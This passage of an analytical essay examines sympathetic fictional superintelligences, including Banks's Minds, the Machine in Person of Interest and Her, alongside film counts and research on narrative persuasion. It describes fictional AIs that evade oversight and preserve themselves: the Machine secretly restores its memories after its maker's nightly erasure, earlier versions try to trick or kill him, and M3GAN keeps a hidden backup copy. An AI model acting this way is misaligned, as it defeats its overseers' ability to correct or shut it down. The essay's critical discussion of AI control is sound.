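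The story is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because the Machines are only as good as their makers' laws. Gizmodo observes that Asimov presents those laws as constraints rather than true benevolence. Many people who worry about AI risk also put their hopes in design. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, argued that people must accept the competitive motives evolution gave them but can choose the motives of their machines, and called for a political movement to regulate those motives. In Asimov's story, a sensible rule about not harming people comes to mean something its makers never intended, which illustrates the difficulty with this approach.

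### The Minds of the Culture

Iain M. Banks imagined a society, the Culture, that had lived with superintelligence for thousands of years and was glad of it. Its population of about thirty trillion lives on spaceships and huge ring-shaped habitats, and people typically live for three or four centuries. They have no money or laws. They can change sex at will and produce mood-altering drugs in their own glands. AIs called Minds run the ships and most of the habitats, and no important task requires a human.

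In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained the Minds' goodwill mainly by their design. Within very broad limits, other AIs design them to want to live, to have new experiences and to understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. Banks also thought that intelligence itself would rule out some bad behaviour. A machine could copy itself until it filled the universe, but he questioned the point of doing so and supposed that any AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring.

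The argument about boredom only works for a mind that already values novelty. Banks's Minds value it because their designers designed them to. A machine that cared only about the digits of pi would have no reason to find a universe of pi calculators dull. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that the novels count against the idea that intelligence makes the Minds kind. Banks's galaxy has many superintelligences outside the Culture that do not share the Minds' values.

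In the Culture, the main defence against a bad Mind is other Minds. Banks wrote that a few of the Culture's AIs develop personality problems, and that these can choose between redesign, a more limited role and supervised exile. He also allowed that self-copying machines break out now and then, usually by accident, and expected that more rounded intelligences would soon deal with them. This is a reasonable defence for a civilisation that already has millions of trustworthy superintelligences, but the first society to build one would have no others to rely on.

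Humans have less power than the Culture's politics suggest. Any citizen can call a referendum on any issue, and everyone the issue affects, human or machine, has one vote. But an AI usually carries out the decision, and on board ship, Banks admitted, the more arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when their guests make suggestions. He gave humans on starships a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites. Humans can leave the Culture, and a large faction did so rather than fight in a war. Being able to leave is a real form of consent, but it would not help them if the Minds ignored a vote, because they cannot force a Mind to do anything.

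Banks built the imbalance into his plots. In *Excession* (1996) the Minds are the protagonists, and Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the main plot takes place over the humans' heads. An archived encyclopaedia article, *The Culture*, quotes another commentator who thought Banks had no alternative, because an anarchy could work only if somebody put the best human qualities beyond corruption, which meant beyond human control.

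The literary critic Alan Jacobs was more suspicious of the Minds. In his New Atlantis essay *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, he pointed out that they invented a language to shape their citizens' thinking, and that they manage other civilisations with open paternalism. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture secretly tries to reform the caste system of the Chelgrians, another species, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs inferred that the Minds can predict and manage people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at anticipating anyone else. He was also troubled by the end of the novel, where an artificial assassin from the Culture kills a man with apparently pointless cruelty. He wrote that the prospect of a malicious Mind "doesn't bear thinking of".

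In a 2010 email interview, Banks told Roberts (2014) that nobody gets it right every time, that the Culture at least admitted its mistake with the Chelgrians, and that what it learned would make later interventions more cautious. This is a good reply about honest error, but it does not address the danger Jacobs raised, because a malicious Mind would not want to admit anything.

### Affection learned from people

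The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) has two superintelligences with similar abilities and very different characters. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the programmer Harold Finch builds the Machine, which watches the country through its cameras and telephones so that the government can prevent terrorism. Finch distrusts the government and, to some extent, the Machine. As Law & Liberty describes, he makes it a closed system that gives the government only social security numbers, so that people have to investigate each case themselves. He also erases its identity every night to stop it from becoming a person.

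In the television series *Person of Interest*, Finch programs the Machine to erase its memories every night. The Machine gets around this by setting up a company under a false name and employing clerks to type its memories back in each day. Finch and his friends go on trusting it, and it deserves their trust, but his main safeguard has failed without his noticing. Flashbacks reveal that he had destroyed dozens of earlier versions, some of which tried to trick or kill him.

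Samaritan, a rival system that comes online later, has few such restraints. According to Reason's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, it classifies everyone as either an asset or a threat to its existence, while the Machine develops an increasingly human affection for the main characters. A Gizmodo recap likened Samaritan's arrival to the start of a police state run by a surveillance machine. The site's later appreciation of the series contrasted the Machine's "small, human good" with the devastation Samaritan causes across whole systems.

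The Machine is better than Samaritan because of how Finch brought it up. He teaches it chess, for example, and then warns it against treating people as pieces it may sacrifice. Samaritan watches the same population through much the same cameras and knows people just as well, but does not care about them. The two machines illustrate the orthogonality thesis about as clearly as Leon and Reynolds do in "Understand".

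The Machine in *Person of Interest* is benevolent but sometimes unsettling. In the third season it directs Finch's team to a congressman whose death would prevent Samaritan, a rival AI, from going live. They refuse to kill him, Samaritan goes live, and many people die. Viewers who have come to trust the Machine have to ask whether it was right and whether they would want a government to own a system that makes such requests. Finch eventually releases a virus that destroys both systems and damages computer networks everywhere, although a copy of the Machine survives. Unlike Samaritan, which would certainly have tried to stop him, the Machine does nothing to prevent this.

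In the comedy *Superintelligence* (2020), an all-powerful AI spends three days studying Carol Peters (Melissa McCarthy), supposedly the most average person on Earth, to decide whether to save, enslave or destroy humanity. It speaks to her in the voice of her favourite celebrity, the talk-show host James Corden, pays off her student debt and encourages her to win back her former boyfriend. World leaders switch off their countries' electronics in the hope of disabling it. With only hours left before the world is due to end, Carol turns down a place in a bunker to help the boyfriend pack for a job abroad. Her choice makes the AI realise that it has not understood people, and it spares humanity.

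A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, worried about the film on its release. The post, *A film titled “Superintelligence” has released in November 2020*, suggested that the public might associate superintelligence with evil and so fail to welcome a machine with good intentions. This is the opposite of the usual worry about kindly portrayals. The writer was also disappointed that a romantic comedy had made the subject look unserious, and that the film appeared above Bostrom's book in Google searches.

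The writer had watched only the trailer and admitted to probably overestimating the risk. The film ends with the AI sparing humanity, so the worry about evil applies more to the trailer than to the story. The complaint about seriousness is stronger, and it resembles Hawking and colleagues' fear about *Transcendence*. Viewers might come away finding superintelligence more appealing but less believable. The post contains no evidence about how viewers reacted.

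Two sequels released in 2025 also feature machines that learn affection. In *M3GAN 2.0*, the robot doll that murdered people in the first film returns to protect the girl she was built for against AMELIA, a military android based on the same technology. Reviewers often compared the change to *Terminator 2*, in which the killing machine of the first film returns as a bodyguard. M3GAN blows up her own body to defeat AMELIA, but has kept a copy of herself on her maker's computer. In *Tron: Ares*, a computer program that a weapons company built as a soldier becomes attached to the woman it must capture and changes sides. Another program, Athena, keeps following the company's orders exactly and wrecks much of a city.

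Neither M3GAN nor Ares is clearly a superintelligence, but their films differ in how much control humans have over them. Ares ends up with one mortal body and could be killed like anyone else, whereas M3GAN has survived the destruction of two bodies, and her maker has only her word that she has changed.

Affection in a machine is compatible with the orthogonality thesis if we assume that a designer must first make it possible. Children become attached to the people who raise them because evolution gave them that tendency, and a machine would need something similar. The MIT Press Reader's *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI* favours nurturing AIs so that they can nurture us in turn, and questions whether hardwiring rules like Asimov's would be enough. But contact with people also teaches a machine what they like to hear, which it could use to deceive them, as a swindler might after months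 with a lonely widow. Carol's AI had three days, nearly unlimited power and a countdown running, and nobody could have told whether its change of heart was genuine.

### Hiding the problem of control

Critics of these stories object that the author assumes away the problem of control. Banks can decide that the Minds are good, and after eight novels a reader may stop noticing that people would be powerless if the Minds were not. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* goes further and treats the citizens' contentment as suspicious. It argues that among trillions of people with unlimited resources, somebody should have raised an army of clones or founded a dangerous cult, yet apparently nobody has. The essay concludes that the Minds must be controlling their population, probably through its genes, and that readers overlook this because the drugs, long lives and spaceships are so appealing.

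Some of this is unfair to Banks, whose own characters raise the objection. LessWrong commenter conscious bob quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, that predicts the Minds will one day start to think humans wasteful and inefficient. The book's main character is fighting against the Culture. Banks told Roberts that he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains at first, though he also admitted that his sympathies were with it all along.

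In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, accepted for the sake of argument that the Culture's Minds were safe but still objected to them. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children. The humans want to be needed, but the Minds don't need them and could do any good work they take on faster and better. Yudkowsky would rather have people gradually become more intelligent themselves, without more powerful minds around them in the meantime. One reader replied that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, to protect them from the sort of person who always tries to seize power.

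A commenter on the dystopia essay offers another defence. If a man's life depended on beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the commenter argues, he would be wise to let the chess program Stockfish choose his moves, and a civilisation at war should leave its decisions to the Minds for the same reason. The comparison depends on the program trying to win on the man's behalf. We can be confident that Stockfish would, but a superintelligence's goals are in doubt.

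The best reply to the critics is that people need a picture of a good outcome to work towards one. The dystopia essay itself opens with acquaintances who want more stories like Banks's for this reason, and its writer agrees that they have a point. Some AI developers have praised the novels in similar terms. Banks described the Culture to Roberts as a place we might hope to reach once we had dealt with all our stupidities, and thought that AIs "smarter and more decent than we are" might help us get there. Critics have also used the novels to think about what a good outcome would be. Yudkowsky's objection describes the future he would prefer, which he worked out by arguing with Banks.

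Banks depicts a good future with AI but does not show how to reach it. When Roberts asked how much conflict there had been in the Culture's past, Banks said that there had probably been a lot, but that he had never worked it out because he was interested in the fully formed Culture. In his essay, AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history, but he does not explain how the people who built the earliest ones became confident that it was safe to let those AIs design their successors.

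## How common sympathetic portrayals are

Many people assume that Samantha, the Minds and Finch's Machine are rare exceptions in fiction about AI, though they may be typical. Researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the public would probably associate AI with a robot uprising, and one named the Terminator. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, Pintér (2026) finds stories of good futures so rare that *Star Trek* is the only clear mainstream example he can name.

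A film set in a grim future can still have lovable robots, as *WALL-E* does, so Pintér could be right about futures even if most machines on screen were friendly.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted stories about intelligent machines by four hopes and four matching fears. Their article *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) drew on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, according to Baker, who writes on AI in popular film. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later asked the British public how it felt about all eight hopes and fears, and their paper *Scary Robots* explains the pairs. The stories in the last column come from the works described above, not from Cave and Dihal.

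| Hope | Matching fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human | *Transcendence* |
| Ease: machines do the work people dislike | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | *WALL-E* |
| Gratification: AI provides pleasure and company | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | *Her* |
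| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns on its owners | *Person of Interest* |

The pairs describe what AI does for people or to them, which is relevant to whether an audience would want the resulting world. They don't cover whether the audience likes or trusts the machine. *Her* belongs under both Gratification and Alienation, however charming Samantha is. The pairs also don't separate superintelligence from less capable machines, since an ordinary program that finds new drugs would serve the hope of Immortality. Only Uprising, which the British questionnaire worded as computers becoming "more powerful than us", comes close to making that distinction.

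A list of four hopes and four fears also doesn't show how many stories express each one. The list would be the same if nine in ten stories ended in an uprising.

Whether people regard a technology as a hope or a fear often depends on control. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, describes this as a core theme of the discussions. One speaker had analysed over 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI.

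In Banks's Culture, the Minds hold nearly all the power, yet the Royal Society describes them as benevolent. Loss of control is therefore an unreliable sign of a frightening story, and a researcher would have to record who holds power separately from whether life is good.

### Counts of films

The largest count comes from a data analyst's blog, Stat Significant, and has not been peer reviewed. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies, and How Frequently is it the Villain?*, written after *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* came out in 2025, covers more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. The analyst trained a model to decide whether each film had an AI character, including robots and virtual assistants, and whether that character was humanity's friend or foe. AI appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, and it was villainous about half the time, a share that has stayed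 constant for seventy years.

If the model classified the films correctly, the claim that AI on screen is mostly hostile is wrong. But the analyst reports no check against human coders, and a plot summary can easily mislead both people and models. Anyone who read only Science Friday's summary of *Transcendence*, for example, would classify Caster as a foe. The friend-or-foe choice is also too crude for the likeable but ruthless Ava in *Ex Machina*, or for *Terminator 2*, which has a friendly machine and a hostile one.

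The half that are not villains may not be sympathetic, because a robot's only role may be to open doors. Villainy also covers much more than the catastrophe that people who worry about AI risk have in mind, since a robot that murders one person is a villain. Stat Significant nevertheless describes the result as a roughly 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation.

Oliveira and Yadollahi looked more closely at a smaller sample, 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. They coded the main plot patterns, the robots' abilities, and their relationships with humans. The robots tended to be either highly sociable or violent and destructive, and the sociable ones were slightly more common. Humans and robots were mostly friends or enemies.

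Sociable robots slightly outnumber violent ones, but the difference means little with only 34 cases. Even if the two types were equally common in fiction, random samples of that size would often be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds sociable. Oliveira and Yadollahi's robots also aren't superintelligences, and the two extremes of their scale combine how sociable a robot is with what it intends to do, so a charming robot that plans to take over would be hard to place.

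In *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, published in The Conversation, Paula Murphy reports that fear of AI stayed remarkably consistent across the more than 50 films she studied about AI of roughly human level. According to Pintér, Murphy's book also describes how AI characters developed from monsters into complex beings capable of love, creativity and self-sacrifice. Both can be true, because film-makers may have learned to make machines more likeable without making the future look any safer.

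### A catalogue by Japanese experts

Most of the evidence from novels comes from Japan. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to collect 115 fictional AIs that first appeared between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 came from novels, 12 from comics, seven from films and three from plays.

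The experts looked for a range of periods and media, works with social impact, and unusual machines. When several AIs were similar, they chose the original. Two experts then scored each AI on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 for qualities such as friendliness to humans, consciousness, ability to learn and connection to a network. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A statistical procedure sorted the AIs into four groups by the similarity of their scores.

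| Group | AIs | Average friendliness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: inflexible, hardly conscious | 18 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Human: human in shape and speech | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy: a vehicle or tool that works with people | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 in *2001*; the fighter plane Yukikaze |
| Infrastructure: networked, learns well, does many tasks | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet in *The Terminator*; Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |

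If we weight each average by the size of its group, we get the friendliness of the whole catalogue:

(18 × 0.58 + 46 × 0.84 + 26 × 0.56 + 25 × 0.82) / 115 ≈ 0.73

That is well above the middle of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the genre is full of hostile machines. The infrastructure group is the most relevant to superintelligence because its members scored highest on learning and range of tasks. The group averaged 0.82, so at most four of its 25 members can have scored zero, and Skynet, perhaps the most famous of them, can't be typical.

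The group is still only a rough stand-in for superintelligence. It also includes the telephone network in Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net", and Osawa and colleagues did not score whether an AI exceeds the best human minds. They defined friendliness only as how friendly the AI is to humans, so a machine that is pleasant to talk to and one that brings about a good world might receive the same score. The group names don't show whether an AI behaves morally either, since HAL is classed as a "buddy" even though he kills most of his crew.

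A bigger difficulty is that the experts included only originals. If a hundred writers had copied Skynet, the experts would have listed Skynet once and left out the copies. This is sensible in a catalogue of ideas, but it removes the repetition we would need to count to learn which portrayals are common. Pintér uses the catalogue to argue that critics of science fiction's stereotyped machines oversimplify. The catalogue does show that writers have imagined many kinds of AI, but not that audiences often encounter them, and only seven of the 115 began in films.

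### Intelligence and morality together

*How Do People See AI in Movies?* (2019), an unscientific film editorial, is the only source here that sorts AIs by both intelligence and morality. In its map of film characters, childlike robots tend to be good and superhuman ones evil, and the largest group is childlike and good. If that pattern holds, friendly robots such as WALL-E could make up most of the half of film AIs that are sympathetic, while most superintelligences are villains.

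Osawa and colleagues' infrastructure group is evidence for the opposite, but the two samples don't directly contradict each other because one consists of films and the other mainly of novels. A novelist can spend chapters on a benevolent Mind's conversation, whereas an action film needs an opponent, and a superintelligence makes a strong one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a common sample.

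The share of fictional superintelligences that are sympathetic is unknown. To measure it, coders would first have to decide whether each character far exceeds the best human minds, and then score liking, trust and the appeal of the outcome separately. They would also need a rule about which part of the story to score, because a character like Lucy would score high on liking at the start of her film and much lower by the middle.

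### How the choice of works changes the answer

Researchers need a list of works before they can code anything, and there is no obvious one. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, notes that a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb returned 735 results in 2020. She describes a book on AI in film by Nadine Hammele, who had to set criteria for which of those results to analyse. Osawa and colleagues point out that searching for the term also misses older works, whose authors wrote about robots or thinking machines before anyone called them AI. Hudson and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly a hundred short stories and left out films, television series, novels and games. Pintér considers excluding these forms an important limitation because they have the most influence.

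Some researchers choose works for what they can teach and don't try to count portrayals. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński et al., 2024), a report by students at SWPS University in Warsaw for Wikimedia Europe, interprets selected films and series in which AI matters to the plot. It also uses a market-research technique that explores people's thinking through metaphors. EDRi's *New report unravels AI narratives in sci-fi cinema and TV* (2024) describes it as a study of central themes and recurring motifs. Such a study can show how a theme works in a story, but it can't be used to estimate what share of fictional machines are sympathetic or superintelligent.

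The numbers in the Polish report come from an Ipsos survey in May 2023, which asked a representative sample of 1,008 Poles about their hopes and concerns for AI in general. According to SWPS University, the main concerns were that AI could take human form (48%), become independent of humans (47%) or form close relationships with them (45%). Samantha does the last two, so *Her* has to make viewers sympathise with a character who does things that almost half of these respondents found worrying. The survey did not measure whether the film does this.

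Even with a complete list, the share of sympathetic portrayals would depend on how much each work counts. Suppose that only five films have a superintelligence, and that a panel of critics, like the Japanese experts, leaves out imitations.

| Invented film | Portrayal | Tickets sold | On the critics' list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hostile | 50 million | Yes |
| B, an imitation of A | Hostile | 30 million | No |
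| C | Sympathetic | 10 million | Yes |
| D | Sympathetic | 6 million | Yes |
| E | Sympathetic | 4 million | Yes |

Three of the five films are sympathetic, or 60%, if each film counts equally. If the films are weighted by audience, the share is (10 + 6 + 4) / 100, or 20%. On the critics' list, it is three out of four, or 75%. Whether these films are mostly hostile therefore depends on how they are counted.

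One hit can also greatly change the weighted figure. If film C had sold 50 million tickets, about as many as *Lucy* sold outside France, the sympathetic share would rise from 20% to 43% (60 / 140).

Counting every work equally suits a historian who wants to know what writers have imagined. For effects on public attitudes, it is better to weight works by audience size, because a story can directly influence only the people it reaches. Ticket sales measure audience size imperfectly, since they leave out television and streaming and can't be compared directly with a novel's sales. Stat Significant ranked films by how often other Wikipedia pages link to them, which may better reflect what people remember. Recent franchises and science fiction from the 1970s and 1980s dominate that ranking. A film that few people discuss would rank low, even if it had changed the minds of those who saw it.

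### Japan, China and the English-speaking world

Cave and Dihal say their pairs describe stories from the English-speaking West, and the Royal Society's account has the same limit. Bode (2024) notes in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that most research that sorts AI stories into types focuses on English-speaking countries. Pintér finds that research on how the media portray AI similarly focuses on Western countries, especially the United States and Britain.

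Osawa and colleagues catalogued 55 AIs from Japan and 52 from the United States, but they did not compare the friendliness of the two sets, so their figures cannot confirm the common belief that Japanese robots are kinder. Experts living in Japan chose the American works, and an American panel might have picked different ones. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge their catalogue's bias towards these two countries and warn that other countries may show different trends.

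The evidence for China is more indirect. Pintér describes a study by Curran and colleagues (2020) comparing American and Chinese newspaper coverage of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go master Lee Sedol. The Chinese newspapers were less inclined to treat the program as a threat. Curran and colleagues attributed this partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic science fiction about AI. But they did not compare novels or films, and Chinese journalists could have had other reasons to welcome the program.

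## How a story could change a belief

Counts of films show which portrayals people are likely to see, but not whether those portrayals change attitudes. Researchers have described five psychological processes that could affect whether they do: absorption in the story, identification with a character, a sense of knowing the character, long exposure to a genre, and seeing a fictional technology work. Most of the evidence comes from stories about crime, health or social groups, so applying it to superintelligence takes some inference.

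### Absorption and fewer objections

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that absorbed readers temporarily lose touch with some of what they know about the real world. Their beliefs can then change in several ways. They raise fewer objections, because objecting would mean stopping to analyse a story they are enjoying. Vivid events start to resemble personal experience, which can shape attitudes powerfully. Readers also come to care about the characters, and then give more weight to their experiences and opinions.

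The film *Lucy* is based on the false claim that people use only a tenth of the brain. A viewer who knows better would probably object if a lecturer said it, but while watching the film she may be too worried about the bag of drugs in Lucy's abdomen to think of the objection.

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death in a shopping centre. They rated how absorbed they were on statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The more absorbed half thought such killings were more likely, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated Katie more favourably. Students became equally absorbed whether the researchers labelled the text a newspaper report or a short story, and the label made little difference to the students' beliefs. This weakens the argument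 that films can't influence adults who know the story is invented.

The students who became absorbed might have held different beliefs from the start. Green and Brock checked this with 50 people and found that earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 participants, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and the story's effect on beliefs shrank too. Their evidence that absorbed readers object less is less direct. In the first experiment, they asked students to list their thoughts but could not sort reactions such as "Horrifying" into agreement and disagreement. In another experiment, with 69 participants, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story.

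Later research partly supports the idea. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found that people resisted stories less than other messages, even when the intention to persuade was obvious. But they also cite a study in which more absorbed audiences thought more about the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that absorbed audiences lose touch with it.

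According to Green and Appel's review, readers are more inclined to believe a claim if the plot depends on it, as the plot of *Lucy* depends on the claim about the brain. The review also found that stories seem to make people examine arguments less closely, which helps weak arguments more than strong ones. The argument that a cleverer being will be kinder is weak when stated outright, so a film-maker who shows it happening may persuade more people than an essayist who argues for it.

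### Identification with a character

In an influential 2001 account of identification, the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen proposed that viewers who identify with a character lose some awareness of themselves and take on the character's perspective and goals while the story lasts. They judge events by whether those events help or hinder the character, and may keep some of these judgements afterwards. Green and Appel report that telling a story from a character's point of view tends to strengthen identification, and that several studies have linked identification to attitude change.

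In *Her*, viewers see nearly everything from Theodore's side. He wants Samantha to stay, so they are likely to see her upgrade as a threat to the romance and give little thought to an unknown system rewriting itself. If some of that reaction lasts after the film, they should be more willing to use an AI companion and less inclined to ask who controls it. In *Transcendence*, a viewer who identifies with Evelyn will come to fear Caster and later regret that fear, as she does. The predicted effect on a viewer's attitudes therefore depends on which character the viewer identifies with.

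*Lucy* has an advantage over films about machines in getting viewers to adopt a superintelligence's perspective. Lucy is an ordinary student when viewers first take her side and only later becomes a superintelligence, whereas Samantha in *Her* is software from her first line. Green and Appel describe experiments in which readers adopted the perspective of a character from another social group more readily when they learned late in the story which group it was.

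Audiences may also wish they were like a character, and Green and Appel note that this happens most often with intelligent and attractive characters. Lucy is both, as is Eddie in *Limitless*. But wanting to be like Lucy gives a viewer a reason to want the drug, and doesn't imply any trust in a machine that somebody else has built.

### Getting to know a machine

Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes proposed in 2005 that parasocial contact, meaning acquaintance with a character through the media, can reduce prejudice. This extended an older theory that friendly contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice. A viewer spends hours with a character, begins to feel that she knows him, and comes to like him. She then treats him as evidence of what people in his group are like, especially if she knows nobody else from it.

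No viewer of *Her* has met a superintelligence, so the conditions for parasocial contact look ideal. But liking Samantha may not change how viewers feel about superintelligences as a group. When a television series features a likeable gay man, viewers can meet real gay men and find out how typical he is. They can't check how typical Samantha is, because no superintelligence exists yet. Viewers might extend their liking for her to present-day chatbots, to all future AI, or only to Scarlett Johansson, who voices her.

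### Repetition and fictional prototypes

George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how years of television shape people's picture of the world. In the genre-specific version, regular viewers of a genre remember many examples of the patterns it repeats, and a single film adds very little to them. When someone asks these viewers how likely one of those patterns is, the examples come easily to mind, so they give a higher estimate.

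Cultivation theory's prediction for AI risk depends on what science fiction repeats. Stat Significant counted about half of the AIs in films as villains, so regular viewers may get no consistent lesson about whether to trust machines. But stories about both kind and hostile AIs show machines far more capable than people, often with recognisably human motives such as love, loneliness or resentment. Cultivation should therefore lead regular viewers to expect powerful machines and to expect them to resemble people. Researchers usually look for such effects in surveys, which cannot easily show that the viewing came before the beliefs.

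David Kirby, who studies science in film, compares fictional technologies to prototypes, which engineers build to convince people that they need an invention and that it works. According to Kirby, a film can make a technology look needed, workable and benign by showing characters using it as an ordinary part of their lives. This may build public support for developing the real technology.

*Her* fits the description well. Theodore is lonely, the operating system, Samantha, works within minutes of installation, and she never turns against him. Unlike an engineer's prototype, which can fail in front of investors, Samantha could fail only if Jonze wrote it into the script. The audience sees a successful product without learning how anyone gave it good goals, which is the hard part if the orthogonality thesis is right.

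### How large the effects are

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with it and 0.19 with attitudes that did. Braddock and Dillard also found correlations of 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, though only five studies had measured behaviour. To compare these figures with differences between groups, we can convert a correlation *r* into standard deviations, assuming two groups of equal size:

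2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

For *r* = 0.17 this gives 0.35, and for *r* = 0.19 it gives 0.39.

More recent figures are slightly lower. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experimental comparisons from 2009 to 2020 that used films, television or radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in attitudes, 0.32 in beliefs, 0.30 in intentions and 0.21 in behaviour. If half of an audience would otherwise have held some opinion, a shift of 0.28 standard deviations would raise the share to about 61%.

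Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between programmes made to educate and those made mainly to entertain, so a Hollywood film could have an effect of this size. But there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect from *Lucy*. Effects tended to be smaller in field experiments than in laboratory or online ones, and most people see films in conditions closer to the field. Also, most of the 63 comparisons behind these averages concerned health (28) or prejudice against groups such as migrants or ethnic minorities (22), and neither subject is much like the danger of a machine that doesn't exist.

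The averages also measure how far viewers move towards a story's intended message, which is clear in a drama about cancer screening. But critics disagreed about whether *Lucy* celebrates its heroine or warns against her, so two viewers might move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

Stories are not clearly more persuasive than other messages with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference across 14 such comparisons. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a correlation of only 0.063 between narrative and persuasion, with significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more.

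Research on environmental persuasion is more relevant to AI risk because its outcomes include how dangerous people think something is. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that narrative evidence significantly raised the perception of risk. Even so, a film's main advantage over an essay may be its audience, since few of the people who bought tickets to *Lucy* would have gone to a lecture on intelligence and final goals.

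### Whether the effects last

Most experimenters question people straight after a story, but public opinion depends on the effects that remain weeks later. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that the influence of fiction can grow over time, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. This may be because people keep thinking about a story that gripped them. The influence could also fade, since opinions tend to last longer when people have reasoned their way to them, and absorbed readers may reason less.

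Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and questioned people immediately and again one to 180 days later. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, but the difference between these figures could be due to chance. Stories had no significant advantage in changing beliefs at either time. Absorption in the story helped to explain the early advantage but not the later one.

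A story can keep its advantage over a brochure even as its own effect fades. Suppose that a story shifts attitudes by 0.40 and a brochure by 0.26, and that both then lose 0.20. The gap is still 0.14, but the story has lost half its effect. Rahmani and colleagues' figures are more useful for judging whether a story's effect lasts, because they compare audiences with people who received no relevant message. They found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, sometimes of months or even years.

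The evidence therefore suggests that a story's effects are more likely to last than to grow. But it may overstate how long a film about AI would influence beliefs. All but two of the studies Oschatz and Marker analysed concerned health, and participants may hear little more about a topic like cancer screening before the follow-up. Someone who watches *Her* will hear a great deal about real AI in that time.

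### Who chooses the story

In most experiments the researcher chooses the story, whereas cinema audiences choose for themselves. Appel, Gabel and colleagues (2025), in *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?*, tested whether people avoid stories that contradict their attitudes, and whether they do so less when the story is fiction. They showed British and American adults a short summary of a story and asked how much they would like to read the story. In the first experiment, with 1,326 participants, the story portrayed a refugee as an inspiring person or as a criminal. In the second, with 1,316, it portrayed Christian believers as leading rich, peaceful lives or as hypocrites. The researchers introduced each story as fiction to some participants and as journalism to others.

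People preferred stories that agreed with them, but only when the portrayal was favourable. The fiction label made no meaningful difference. The correlation between people's attitude to the group and their interest in the story was 0.46 for the inspiring refugee and 0.43 for the contented believers. It was practically zero for the criminal and the hypocrites, so people were about equally willing to read an unflattering story whatever they thought of the group.

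If the same holds for AI, *Her* will mostly attract people who already feel warmly towards machines, while *The Terminator* will attract people regardless of how they feel about them. Sympathetic films would then have less room to change minds, and a survey might find that their fans trust AI more even if the films had no effect. Appel and colleagues also asked their participants about AI, but only as filler to disguise the study's purpose.

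They measured willingness to read, not actual choices, and their summaries made the slant of each story plain. People often choose a film for its star or its car chases. Someone who bought a ticket to *Lucy* to see Johansson may not have known it involved superintelligence, so the film could have reached people who would have avoided one that openly praised AI.

### Making a distant danger feel close

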